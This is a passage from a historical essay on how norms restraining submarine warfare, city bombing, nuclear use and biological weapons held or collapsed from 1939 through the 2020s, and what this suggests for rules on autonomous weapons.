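German submarines began the war with orders to respect prize law. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, one of them sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. The German government denied responsibility, which suggests that it still thought its audience cared about the rule.

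Over the following months the German navy relaxed the rule, allowing surprise attacks on ships that used their radios, then on ships without lights and on armed ships, and later on almost any ship in certain waters. Britain was arming its merchant ships again and telling them to report submarines. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink every ship they found at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Each exception had some military reason, but together they left very little of the rule.

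The American navy abandoned the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship that morning, but Stark was not responding to that. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009), a history of the decision, traces a year of preparation. Plans from December 1940 let fleet commanders close "strategical areas" to merchant ships. In February 1941 Stark told the commander in Asia to presume that Japan's military controlled all shipping in those areas. By September Stark and the navy's chief planner had decided to begin unrestricted attacks as soon as war broke out, without waiting for Japan to violate the rule first.

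Holwitt found no document showing that Stark consulted the navy secretary or the president. HistoryNet's reviewer of *Execute Against Japan* accepts this but doubts that it settles the matter, because Roosevelt followed naval affairs closely and liked to be able to deny things.

American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships. The campaign cut off food as well as oil, and Holwitt thinks hunger ashore killed far more people than the sinkings did. Yet the navy never declared the campaign lawful. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorization to break the rule, but the navy's legal instructions, reissued in April 1944, still required submarine crews to obey it.

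Captains had to set the limits themselves. Slade Cutter sank three fishing boats in three days, with no survivors, and asked Admiral Charles Lockwood what to do about such craft. Lockwood replied, "let your conscience be your guide", and Cutter stopped sinking them. In January 1943 Dudley Morton sank a transport, surfaced and had his crew fire on the lifeboats and the men in the water, to keep Japanese soldiers from getting ashore. Many of those in the water and the boats were Indian prisoners of war. The navy did not discipline Morton. Holwitt regards the shooting as a consequence of the decision of 7 December, since a captain ordered to ignore one law of naval war had no guidance on which others still applied.

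### The judgment on Dönitz

Karl Dönitz had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. At the Nuremberg trial in 1946, his defence lawyer obtained written answers from Chester Nimitz, the American admiral who had commanded in the Pacific. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes the lawyer as saying that the aim was to show that both navies had read the London agreement the same way, and that Germany's conduct was therefore legal.

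The judges did not accept that conclusion. They did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had violated the Protocol by ordering the sinking of neutral ships in war zones and by forbidding rescues. The defence had argued that aircraft made rescue too dangerous. The judges replied that a commander who cannot rescue a crew may not sink the ship and must let it pass, according to the judgment reproduced on the French history site PHDN. Citing the British order for the Skagerrak and Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted warfare from its first day in the war, they did not base the sentence on Dönitz's breaches of submarine law. He received ten years for other crimes. He had told the court that he would do exactly the same again, according to TracesOfWar's *Final statement Karl Dönitz*.

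The judgment upheld the rule as law but showed that navies could break it without punishment if their enemies had done the same. Nimitz expected the United States to wage unrestricted submarine warfare again in a future war. In 1994 the San Remo Manual, an unofficial code of naval law written by legal and naval experts, confirmed that the Protocol was still in force. But the manual lets a warship attack an enemy merchant ship that sails in a convoy, carries serious weapons or otherwise contributes effectively to military action. Much of the shipping of 1942 would have met at least one of these conditions. No navy since 1945 has had comparable reasons to hunt merchant ships with submarines, so there is no good evidence that the rule again restrains navies in practice.

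### Bombing: from a ban on balloons to the destruction of cities

The first rule on bombing from the air came from the 1899 Hague conference, which also renounced gas shells. The delegates banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had proposed the time limit. He argued that balloons could not yet hit a particular target, but that an accurate flying weapon might one day shorten battles and spare lives. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not sign. The Hague rules on land war also forbade bombarding undefended towns, but it was unclear whether a city far behind the front, with a few guns around it, counted as defended.

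A commission of lawyers tried to settle this in 1922–23. Their draft prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives. If an objective could not be hit without bombing the surrounding civilians indiscriminately, airmen were not to attack it. No government adopted the draft. In 1932 a disarmament conference considered abolishing bombing but did not reach an agreement, partly because Britain wanted to keep bombers for policing its empire.

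Many airmen thought such limits would do more harm than good. In *The most humane of all weapons*, Goddard and Larkin (2023) studied the debates of these years and found serious moral arguments for bombing civilians. Advocates said that air forces able to terrify a population could end wars quickly or deter them.

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments concerned to promise publicly not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. This rule was made on the first day of a war, which was more than the Red Cross had achieved for gas in 1918. German bombing and shelling still killed thousands of civilians in Warsaw that month. But Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities for about eight months, and British aircraft dropped leaflets over German towns instead.

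Britain and Germany gave up their restraint in small steps. After German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, the British cabinet authorized attacks on industry in the Ruhr. In August German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake, and the British raided Berlin the next night. In September the German air force began its long campaign against London. Both governments continued to describe their targets as military or industrial.

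Poor accuracy made that description almost meaningless. In August 1941 a British official compared aircrews' reports with photographs and found that only a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The 1923 draft would have required the air force to call off most of its night raids. In February 1942 it was ordered to aim at the morale of German civilians, above all industrial workers, and therefore at the districts where they lived. Goddard and Larkin say British and American bombing killed more than 600,000 people in Germany, a figure at the upper end of historians' estimates. They say a single night raid on Tokyo in March 1945, five months before Hiroshima, killed over 100,000.

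### What rebuilt the rule on bombing

The limit on bombing cities did not return after the Second World War. The Nuremberg judges convicted nobody of bombing cities. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt mainly with civilians who had fallen into enemy hands, and American bombers destroyed much of urban North Korea in the years that followed. In 1956 the ICRC drafted rules against indiscriminate bombing, but governments abandoned them, partly because they would also have restricted nuclear weapons.

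The change came during the Vietnam War. In December 1968 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously affirmed that attacks on the civilian population as such were forbidden. From 1974 to 1977 governments negotiated new treaties in Geneva. One of them, Additional Protocol I, outlawed area bombing, in which an attacker treats several separate military targets in a city as one target and bombs the whole area. The Protocol also forbids attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

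Accurate weapons, outrage over Vietnam, the arrival of new states and the gradual build-up of law may all have helped cause this. Scholars whom Goddard and Larkin survey stress the build-up of law or public anger, and add that precision weapons later let the American air force follow the norm. But better weapons cannot explain the vote in Geneva, because most of the governments there had no laser-guided bombs. Although American aircraft had used them since 1968, fewer than one in ten American bombs were guided even in the 1991 war against Iraq.

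The new states probably influenced the text more. Many were former colonies, some of which European aircraft had bombed, and few had bomber fleets whose use they wanted to keep unrestricted. The Vietnam War gave them an occasion to act, and they could start from the wording of the 1923 and 1956 drafts. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the basic rule against attacking civilians.

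Accuracy matters more in explaining why air forces obey the rule against bombing cities. An air force that can hit a power station with two bombs loses little by sparing the streets around it. Realists, who explain military policy by power and interest, conclude that the American air force prefers precision because it works. Counterexamples, in which an air force expected to gain by burning a city but refrained on principle, are hard to find.

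Goddard and Larkin reverse the usual account, arguing that a commitment to precision bombing strengthened the norm against killing civilians and also changed its meaning. In the 1930s better bombers and bombsights offered American air officers a doctrine of precise attacks on industry, which would also help them win independence from the army. They adopted their opponents' moral language and defended the doctrine as a way to spare civilians. In Goddard and Larkin's view, people came to judge bombing by whether the air force had followed a precise procedure, rather than by whether civilians died. That would explain how American officers could believe in distinguishing civilians from military targets while their bombs killed huge numbers of civilians. The evidence is American and mostly from before 1945, so it does little to explain why Britain, whose air force had deliberately bombed residential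 districts, later accepted the treaty. But the meaning of human control could change in the same way if an army can satisfy the rule by recording that an officer approved each strike.

### Legro's comparison of three restraints

Gas, submarines and bombing are close to a natural experiment, because the same governments made choices about all three in the same war. Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) uses this to test whether strong rules produce restraint, in which case belligerents should have kept best to the rules that were most specific, longest-lasting and most widely accepted. The submarine rule was detailed and nearly every important navy had accepted it, yet Germany was abandoning it within weeks of the war's start. Bombing had no treaty of its own, but Britain and Germany spared each other's cities for months. They also kept to the gas ban with each other until the end of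 the war, although it had no means of enforcement and many reservations.

Legro found a better guide in what he called organizational culture, the beliefs within a military service about how it should fight. These beliefs shape what a service buys and trains for, how it interprets the enemy's behaviour, and what it advises its government to do. The German navy had concluded from the experience of 1917 that submarines could defeat Britain by sinking its merchant ships, and it soon pressed for the rule to be lifted. The British navy thought in terms of battleships and saw submarines mainly as weapons against warships, so it held back longer. With bombing the roles were reversed. Britain's air force had long believed that bombers could win a war by striking the enemy's industry and morale, while Germany's had concentrated more on supporting the army. Neither army had much enthusiasm for gas.

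Military advantage is a rival explanation for why the rules gave way. Holwitt relies on it for the Pacific, arguing that Japan could not fight without imported supplies and that the United States could not cut them off under prize law. It explains Germany's conduct in 1939 less well. The German navy had 57 submarines, fewer than half of them suited to the Atlantic. That was too few to starve Britain but enough to anger neutrals, as submarine attacks had in 1917, so a navy weighing only military advantage might have kept to the rules for longer.

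Fear of retaliation explains more than Legro allows if it is combined with how clear the line was between what was allowed and what was banned. That line was clear for gas and blurred for bombing. At sea, Britain could do little to retaliate in kind because its blockade had already driven most German merchant ships from the oceans. This explanation fits all three outcomes, but so would many others, since three cases are too few to rule out a theory with two variables. Legro's theory has the advantage of also predicting which country would loosen a restraint first.

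Another difficulty is that military beliefs themselves have causes. Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma on gas helped to keep armies unready for it. If they are right, the norm was partly responsible for the effect that Legro credits to military culture, but it acted earlier, while armies were deciding what to buy and practise.

The American record is the hardest test for Legro, whose main cases were British and German. American submarine crews had trained for a lawful war. Under their published doctrine, they were not even to try to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone. Richard Voge, who commanded one of the submarines, called the order of 7 December as startling as the Japanese attack. Legro's argument still holds if the relevant beliefs are those of Stark's planners, who had prepared for an economic war against Japan, but he would then need a way to tell in advance whose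 beliefs will prevail. The air force is a clearer exception. It was proud of its doctrine of precision bombing, but it firebombed Tokyo after months of disappointing results against Japanese factories.

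## Nuclear weapons: a habit of non-use that began during the Korean War

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although the nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty against using them. Deterrence, or fear of nuclear retaliation, is the usual explanation, but it does not easily explain why the United States also held back in wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) compares the 1945 decision with those in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and argues that a taboo is needed to explain the pattern.

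Tannenwald searched the records for officials who mentioned a taboo or called nuclear use wrong. Some officials saw other people's disapproval as a disadvantage of using nuclear weapons, which Tannenwald calls an instrumental effect of the norm. Others shared the disapproval, which is a substantive effect. The records also give many practical reasons for restraint, and their importance differed from war to war.

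### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

At least 80 percent of Americans surveyed after World War II approved of the atomic bombings. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. Officials hardly debated whether to use it, because they had assumed for years that they would.

According to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), Truman halted further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission and kept the decision to use them for the president alone.

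The stigma on poison gas also affected how people saw the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested that the bomb might become unusable, as gas had, because "public opinion would disapprove". When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department played them down, apparently because officials feared comparisons with gas. In 1948 a United Nations commission formally grouped atomic, chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. Soviet diplomats, whose country had no bomb until 1949, campaigned for a ban on using it. A communist-led petition against the bomb in 1950 attracted some 500 million signatures, by Tannenwald's count.

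Tannenwald gives four sources for the taboo: protest, Soviet diplomacy, Truman's scruples and repetition. If leaders leave a weapon unused often enough, for whatever reason, non-use becomes a convention, and people eventually feel obliged to keep to it. That habit could start only in a war in which someone had the bomb and a reason to use it.

### Truman's remark and the allied alarm

Korea was the first such war. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in late November Chinese armies drove back the American-led United Nations force. On 30 November a reporter asked Truman whether his promise to take all necessary steps included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," he replied, according to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1950). He added that the government had always been considering using the bomb, but in the same answer he called it a terrible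 weapon that should not be used on innocent men, women and children. Later that day the White House announced that only the president could authorize an atomic attack and that he had not done so.

The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington, and Canada was alarmed too. The University of Toronto's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* summarizes a memorandum in which Canadian diplomats warned on 3 December that using the bomb could break up the alliance and would waste the West's ultimate weapon in an area of secondary importance. Both objections were practical, though in making the first, the diplomats assumed that the public found the bomb uniquely frightening.

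On 7 December Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, noted that Attlee asked for this in writing. Truman refused, saying that writing it down would not make a man's word any better. His advisers then persuaded him to retreat, so the nearest thing to a wartime agreement on nuclear use lasted one day. In the joint statement of 8 December, which the Truman Library reprints, he expressed the hope that the world would never need the bomb and promised only to keep Attlee "informed". American officials later had the original promise removed from the minutes they exchanged with the British. The difference between informing and consulting also later troubled relations with Canada, according to the University of Toronto's *Truman-Attlee Discussions*.

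Truman's military advisers had practical reasons for restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they had too few bombs to spare any from the defence of Europe. They saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official also warned that the bomb would affect world opinion quite differently from conventional bombing, even if the military results were the same.

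Truman later said that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, recalled that the air force chief had dropped the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely scratched it. The general reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. These recollections may flatter the people involved, and Truman had not ruled out the bomb completely. In April 1951 the new commander in Korea, Matthew Ridgway, received authority for an atomic strike if the enemy launched a major air attack from outside the country.

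A majority of American voters supported using the bomb in Korea in November 1951, according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, so they were not what held Truman back. The objections came mainly from abroad, as American planners had expected. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, a policy paper from early 1950 that predicted Western Europeans would have more doubts than Americans about the justice of a nuclear war.

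Tannenwald argues that some of the practical reasons were effects of the stigma. American forces had not trained for battlefield nuclear war, partly because Truman had shown little interest in preparing for it. Officers who wanted to use the bomb also tended to find suitable targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. The point about training is convincing, but the disagreement about targets is harder to interpret, since an officer might have opposed using the bomb because he saw nothing worth bombing.

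### Eisenhower and Dulles try to break the "tabu"

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, determined to end the war. The United States now had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, so they were no longer scarce. At a National Security Council (1953) meeting on 11 February, Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target for small atomic weapons. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. Dulles wanted to "break down this false distinction". On 31 March the two men told the council that "somehow or other the tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that they could not use an atomic bomb in the present state of world opinion.

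This is unusually good evidence that a norm existed, because Eisenhower and Dulles were speaking in secret and had no reason to exaggerate a constraint they resented. But they had many other concerns. In late March, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, General J. Lawton Collins doubted that atomic weapons would do much in Korea, because recent tests had shown that well-dug-in soldiers could survive very close to an explosion. He thought the crowded ports of Pusan and Inchon, which supplied the American side, were better targets for a Soviet bomb. At the same meeting, the diplomat Paul Nitze said that no unshakeable policy prevented the use of the bomb, and that the question was whether the advantages would outweigh the disadvantages.

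Eisenhower kept pressing. On 6 May he told the National Security Council that the bomb was "simply another weapon in our arsenal", and a week later he suggested to the council that atomic attacks might be cheaper than shipping conventional shells across the Pacific. The chiefs still saw no good strategic targets inside Korea, but they thought any wider war against China would require atomic weapons.

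On 20 May the National Security Council adopted a plan for such a war as a general guide, in case the truce talks failed. According to Tannenwald, the plan would have begun with mustard gas, to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and expose them to atomic weapons. Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" about the plan was that Soviet aircraft might attack the almost undefended cities of Japan. Tannenwald writes that Eisenhower and Dulles seemed far more concerned about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. That fits the February and March meetings but not the one on 20 May, when the council was discussing an actual plan of attack. The allies also objected partly out of fear. Eisenhower told the council in March that they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war.

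China accepted a truce a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald makes the more modest claim that the taboo slowed the decision about using the bomb by keeping leaders from making it casually. The records support this, although doubts about targets also slowed the decision.

In December, at a conference in Bermuda, Eisenhower and Dulles sought British and French support for "normalizing the use of atomic weapons", in the words of the National Security Council minutes. Winston Churchill, again prime minister, predicted worldwide revulsion and feared Soviet attacks on British cities. But in his last private talk with Eisenhower, he seemed to worry more about an announcement than about the weapons' use. By the end of the decade Dulles's campaign had failed. Eisenhower told him in 1958 that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of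 American opinion opposed their nuclear policy.

### Vietnam

The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although it had thousands of warheads and small ones could have destroyed North Vietnam's ports, bridges and railways. According to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, fear of direct nuclear retaliation counted "very little, if at all". The main practical worry was that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war and force the United States to use more nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk was smaller than civilian officials did.

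Moral objections appear more often in the records of these years than in those of 1953, and fewer people dispute them. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider using nuclear weapons. A White House memorandum of 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war and described the last, laying waste to part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, as "virtually unthinkable". These papers are better evidence than McNamara's account in 1997, because by then he was a well-known critic of nuclear weapons. He said that world opinion had played no part because the government had thought nuclear use wrong and militarily undesirable. But world opinion did concern George Ball, a senior diplomat, who warned President Johnson in 1965 that the United States would be accused of using the bomb only against people who were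 not white.

In 1965 the physicist Samuel Cohen unintentionally tested why officials objected to using nuclear weapons when he described several imaginary ones to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would produce only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would be in the United States. The planners rejected them all. If they had objected only to fallout or dead civilians, some of these designs should have appealed to them. Cohen concluded that the taboo was on setting off a nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects. The story is his own recollection, but he wanted to sell the weapons, so he had little reason to invent such firm resistance.

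Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, developed Duck Hook, a plan for a huge attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests in October. Tannenwald thinks Nixon would probably have used nuclear weapons if he could have kept their use secret, as he kept the bombing of Cambodia secret. The cancellation is weaker evidence for a nuclear taboo than it first appears, because the protesters opposed the whole war and knew nothing of the plan. Nixon later wrote that either a nuclear attack or the bombing of North Vietnam's dikes would have caused an uproar that damaged American policy everywhere. He held back because of the consequences he expected, and he thought at least one conventional attack would also horrify the public.

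### The Gulf War

In the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. The desert offered isolated military targets, so a small bomb could have killed soldiers without killing many civilians. Yet President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used poison gas. When the secretary of defense asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that."

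Realists can reply that the coalition was winning and did not need the bomb. Tannenwald accepts this but asks why officials thought using it required a special need. It is plausible that they had invested in conventional alternatives partly because the bomb was so hard to use, but the war is still a poor test of the taboo because nobody had to choose between it and defeat. Bush's officials also made vague nuclear threats to hide their decision, because keeping Iraq uncertain was useful to them.

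Tannenwald argues that the taboo also had an unwelcome effect, because making nuclear weapons seem uniquely terrible drew attention away from other destructive methods. During the war, coalition aircraft wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and shortages. A rule on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect. If governments condemn drones that attack without a human decision, target-selection software may seem acceptable simply because a person approves each name, however briefly.

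### Paul's tradition of non-use

The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), explains much of the same history without relying on a taboo. In his account, the bomb's effects are so terrible that a leader who used it would gain a dreadful reputation and set a precedent for others. Leaders therefore hold back out of self-interest, and each time they do, the tradition grows stronger. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word because governments have repeatedly considered using nuclear weapons and still keep war plans for them, which a real taboo would rule out.

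Paul's account fits Eisenhower and Nixon well but Cohen's audience less well, since reputation alone does not obviously explain why all those officials rejected even a nuclear device that would explode at home. But Paul's theory overlaps with Tannenwald's. Using the bomb can ruin a reputation only if somebody disapproves of its use, so Paul's theory requires an audience that holds something like Tannenwald's norm. And when Tannenwald calls the taboo instrumental, she is describing leaders who worry about their reputation.

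The moral and reputational explanations for non-use differ most clearly over what a leader would do in secret. A leader who thinks a weapon is wrong can be expected to refuse it even if nobody would find out, while one who cares only about reputation can be expected to use it. Leaders hardly ever face this choice with nuclear weapons, because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion over a battlefield. They could face it every day with autonomous drones, since outsiders often cannot tell whether an operator approved an attack. A tradition based on reputation would therefore be much weaker for drones than for nuclear weapons.

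### What Americans tell pollsters

Survey experiments suggest that the public, at least, has no taboo against using nuclear weapons. For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked about 750 Americans to read a news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had only a 45 percent chance, about half did. More people said they would approve of a nuclear attack if the government had already carried it out. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public judges nuclear use mainly by its military usefulness.

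Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) posed a choice resembling that of 1945. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, three nationally representative groups of American adults read invented news reports in which Iran sinks an American warship and a ground war follows. The president can march on Tehran, losing 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. About 56 percent preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly 60 percent would have approved of it. When the death toll was 2 million, about 48 percent preferred the attack, but approval stayed near 60 percent. About 67 percent preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000, roughly eleven points more than preferred the nuclear attack with the same toll. That small difference is a rough measure of aversion to nuclear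 weapons as such.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these scenarios are fictional and lack real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, another reply, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested and argues that the theory behind it is flawed. The survey scenarios also present the choice between soldiers' lives and foreign civilians' lives as certain, but no general can promise a president that one bomb will end a war.

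These objections do not show that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, but Tannenwald's best evidence does not depend on that claim. Most Americans favoured using the bomb in Korea in 1951, and Truman still did not use it. The norm worked through presidents, their advisers and foreign governments. The surveys do show that voters might not stop a president who wanted to break it, so public revulsion is a weaker safeguard than campaigners may hope.

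### Nuclear threats since 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine has put the norm under more open pressure than any war since Korea. When the invasion began in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never known, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September, with his army in retreat, he said he was not bluffing about using every available weapon. He then said the United States had set a precedent in Japan, which challenged the norm directly by treating Hiroshima as a legitimate example.

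Other governments answered quickly. The United States privately threatened severe consequences, and in November 2022 China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke publicly against the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Putin had already said in October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense, but he did not call it wrong.

In November 2024 Russia changed its doctrine to allow nuclear use in response to attacks by a non-nuclear state that has a nuclear power's support. Ukraine had by then occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and in June 2025 its drones damaged nuclear-capable bombers at their bases. Russia replied with conventional weapons both times. Fear of an American response, the risk of losing Chinese support and the limited value of nuclear weapons against dispersed troops could each explain why it didn't use them. Non-use has survived, but no Kremlin records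 comparable to Eisenhower's minutes are available to establish the reason.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550 and never restricted their use, but its end removes one of the agreements that set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. The United States and Israel fought Iran that year without using nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence of a taboo because they had conventional superiority, as the coalition against Iraq did in 1991.

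### Starting a habit after use has begun

The norm against using nuclear weapons began during the Korean War, when the United States, for mixed reasons, did not use the ones it had. Neither Truman nor Eisenhower signed a rule on nuclear weapons during the war, but later leaders treated the non-use as a precedent. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki, more than eighty years ago, so this case does not show how to repair a broken norm.

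Military users of autonomous weapons and target-selection software are setting precedents for use, not for restraint. Some American officers in the 1950s shared Bode and Huelss's belief that using a weapon makes it normal, but they welcomed the prospect. General Kenneth Nichols urged atomic attacks in Korea to show that the United States would use any weapon it had, which Tannenwald reads as an attempt to keep the bomb from acquiring a special status. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. No president took the officers' advice, so nobody can know whether they were right.

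A weapon can be banned after frequent use, as gas was after 1918. But such a ban requires diplomats to agree on a text and armies to give up an existing practice, and the nuclear case offers an example of neither. It is a better guide to practices that are still rare. For example, if armies seldom let a machine choose individual people to attack, a belligerent that could do so but openly refused might still set a precedent.

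A habit of not letting machines decide to kill would be harder to keep than the nuclear one. Only the president can decide to use American nuclear weapons, but thousands of junior officers and programmers can decide how much freedom to give a drone. Allies might partly make up for this if they supply the weapons and insist on seeing how the software works. Attlee had no veto in 1950, but Truman needed British support in Korea and Europe, so he had reason to listen.

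## Limits the United States accepted during and just after the Vietnam War

In November 1969, with nearly half a million American troops in Vietnam, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether. Gerald Ford gave up most military uses of herbicides in April 1975, and in 1977 the United States signed a treaty against manipulating the weather and other natural processes in war. These three commitments still stand, whereas Germany's submarine pledges of 1915 and 1916 lasted only months. How much they show about wartime restraint depends on whether American forces were using the weapons at the time and wanted to keep them.

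### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War but was not using them in Vietnam. Critics at home and abroad accused it of chemical warfare because it was using tear gas and herbicides there. In March 1968, nerve gas drifting from an army test in Utah apparently killed some 6,000 sheep, which added to the alarm. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological policy because he expected the criticism to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes the declassified papers.

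Much of the advice came from scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave Henry Kissinger, a former colleague, studies arguing that germ weapons were dangerous and of little use. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger in October to have the government renounce germ weapons and destroy its stocks.

Most of the government agreed. National Security Council staff wrote that month that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could confine them to a target or predict how well they would work. They acted too slowly for effective retaliation, and in an all-out war with the Soviet Union they would add little to nuclear weapons. Milder agents might help, but only against a poor country that could not hit back. If the United States kept its full program, "the political costs would be unacceptable," with "no offsetting military advantages". Only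 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed limiting the program to defensive research.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, lethal or not, and support a British draft treaty against them. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that germ warfare might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He also promised never to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, but the army kept its nerve gas for retaliation.

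The secret order behind the speech, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), exempted tear gas and herbicides, the chemicals American forces were using. The council's staff had noted that tear gas "made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer U.S. casualties". The government had justified it as a humane weapon, but soldiers were now using it with high explosives. The order also required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programs separately, which made it easier to renounce biological weapons while continuing to spray chemicals.

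*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a different picture of the weapons, saying that Nixon ended the program just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. But a weapon can work in tests and still have no role in a country's war plans. Meselson also warned that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had more to lose than to gain if germ weapons spread.

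### A treaty without inspectors

The British draft covered only biological weapons. The Soviet Union, North Vietnam's main arms supplier, wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty but dropped this condition in March 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing on 10 April 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam.

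The convention went further than the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had not restricted stockpiles. Its members may not develop, make or keep biological agents except in types and quantities justified by protective or other peaceful purposes. But nobody had the power to inspect them, and a government that suspected cheating could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this because they had already decided to give up biological weapons and believed that nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Senate approved neither the convention nor the Geneva Protocol during Nixon's first term. The convention took effect in March 1975.

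By then the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It set up Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian drug and vaccine research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but he later led an investigation in Russia that showed most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had violated the treaty.

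The United States did not fully comply either. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such discoveries, and the secrecy of American defensive research, fed Soviet suspicions that the United States had never really ended its own program. Those suspicions may help explain why the Soviet Union had a program, but they hardly explain its size. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, which the administration of George W. Bush rejected in July 2001. It doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would put defense research and business secrets at risk.

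Soviet leaders hid the program, which showed that they expected other governments to condemn it. The norm had therefore survived in the sense that Finnemore and Sikkink's work suggests, but it did not stop them from making the weapons. A ban on autonomous attack would be even harder for inspectors to check, because a software update can add or remove the forbidden function.

### Herbicides: suspended in wartime, renounced afterwards

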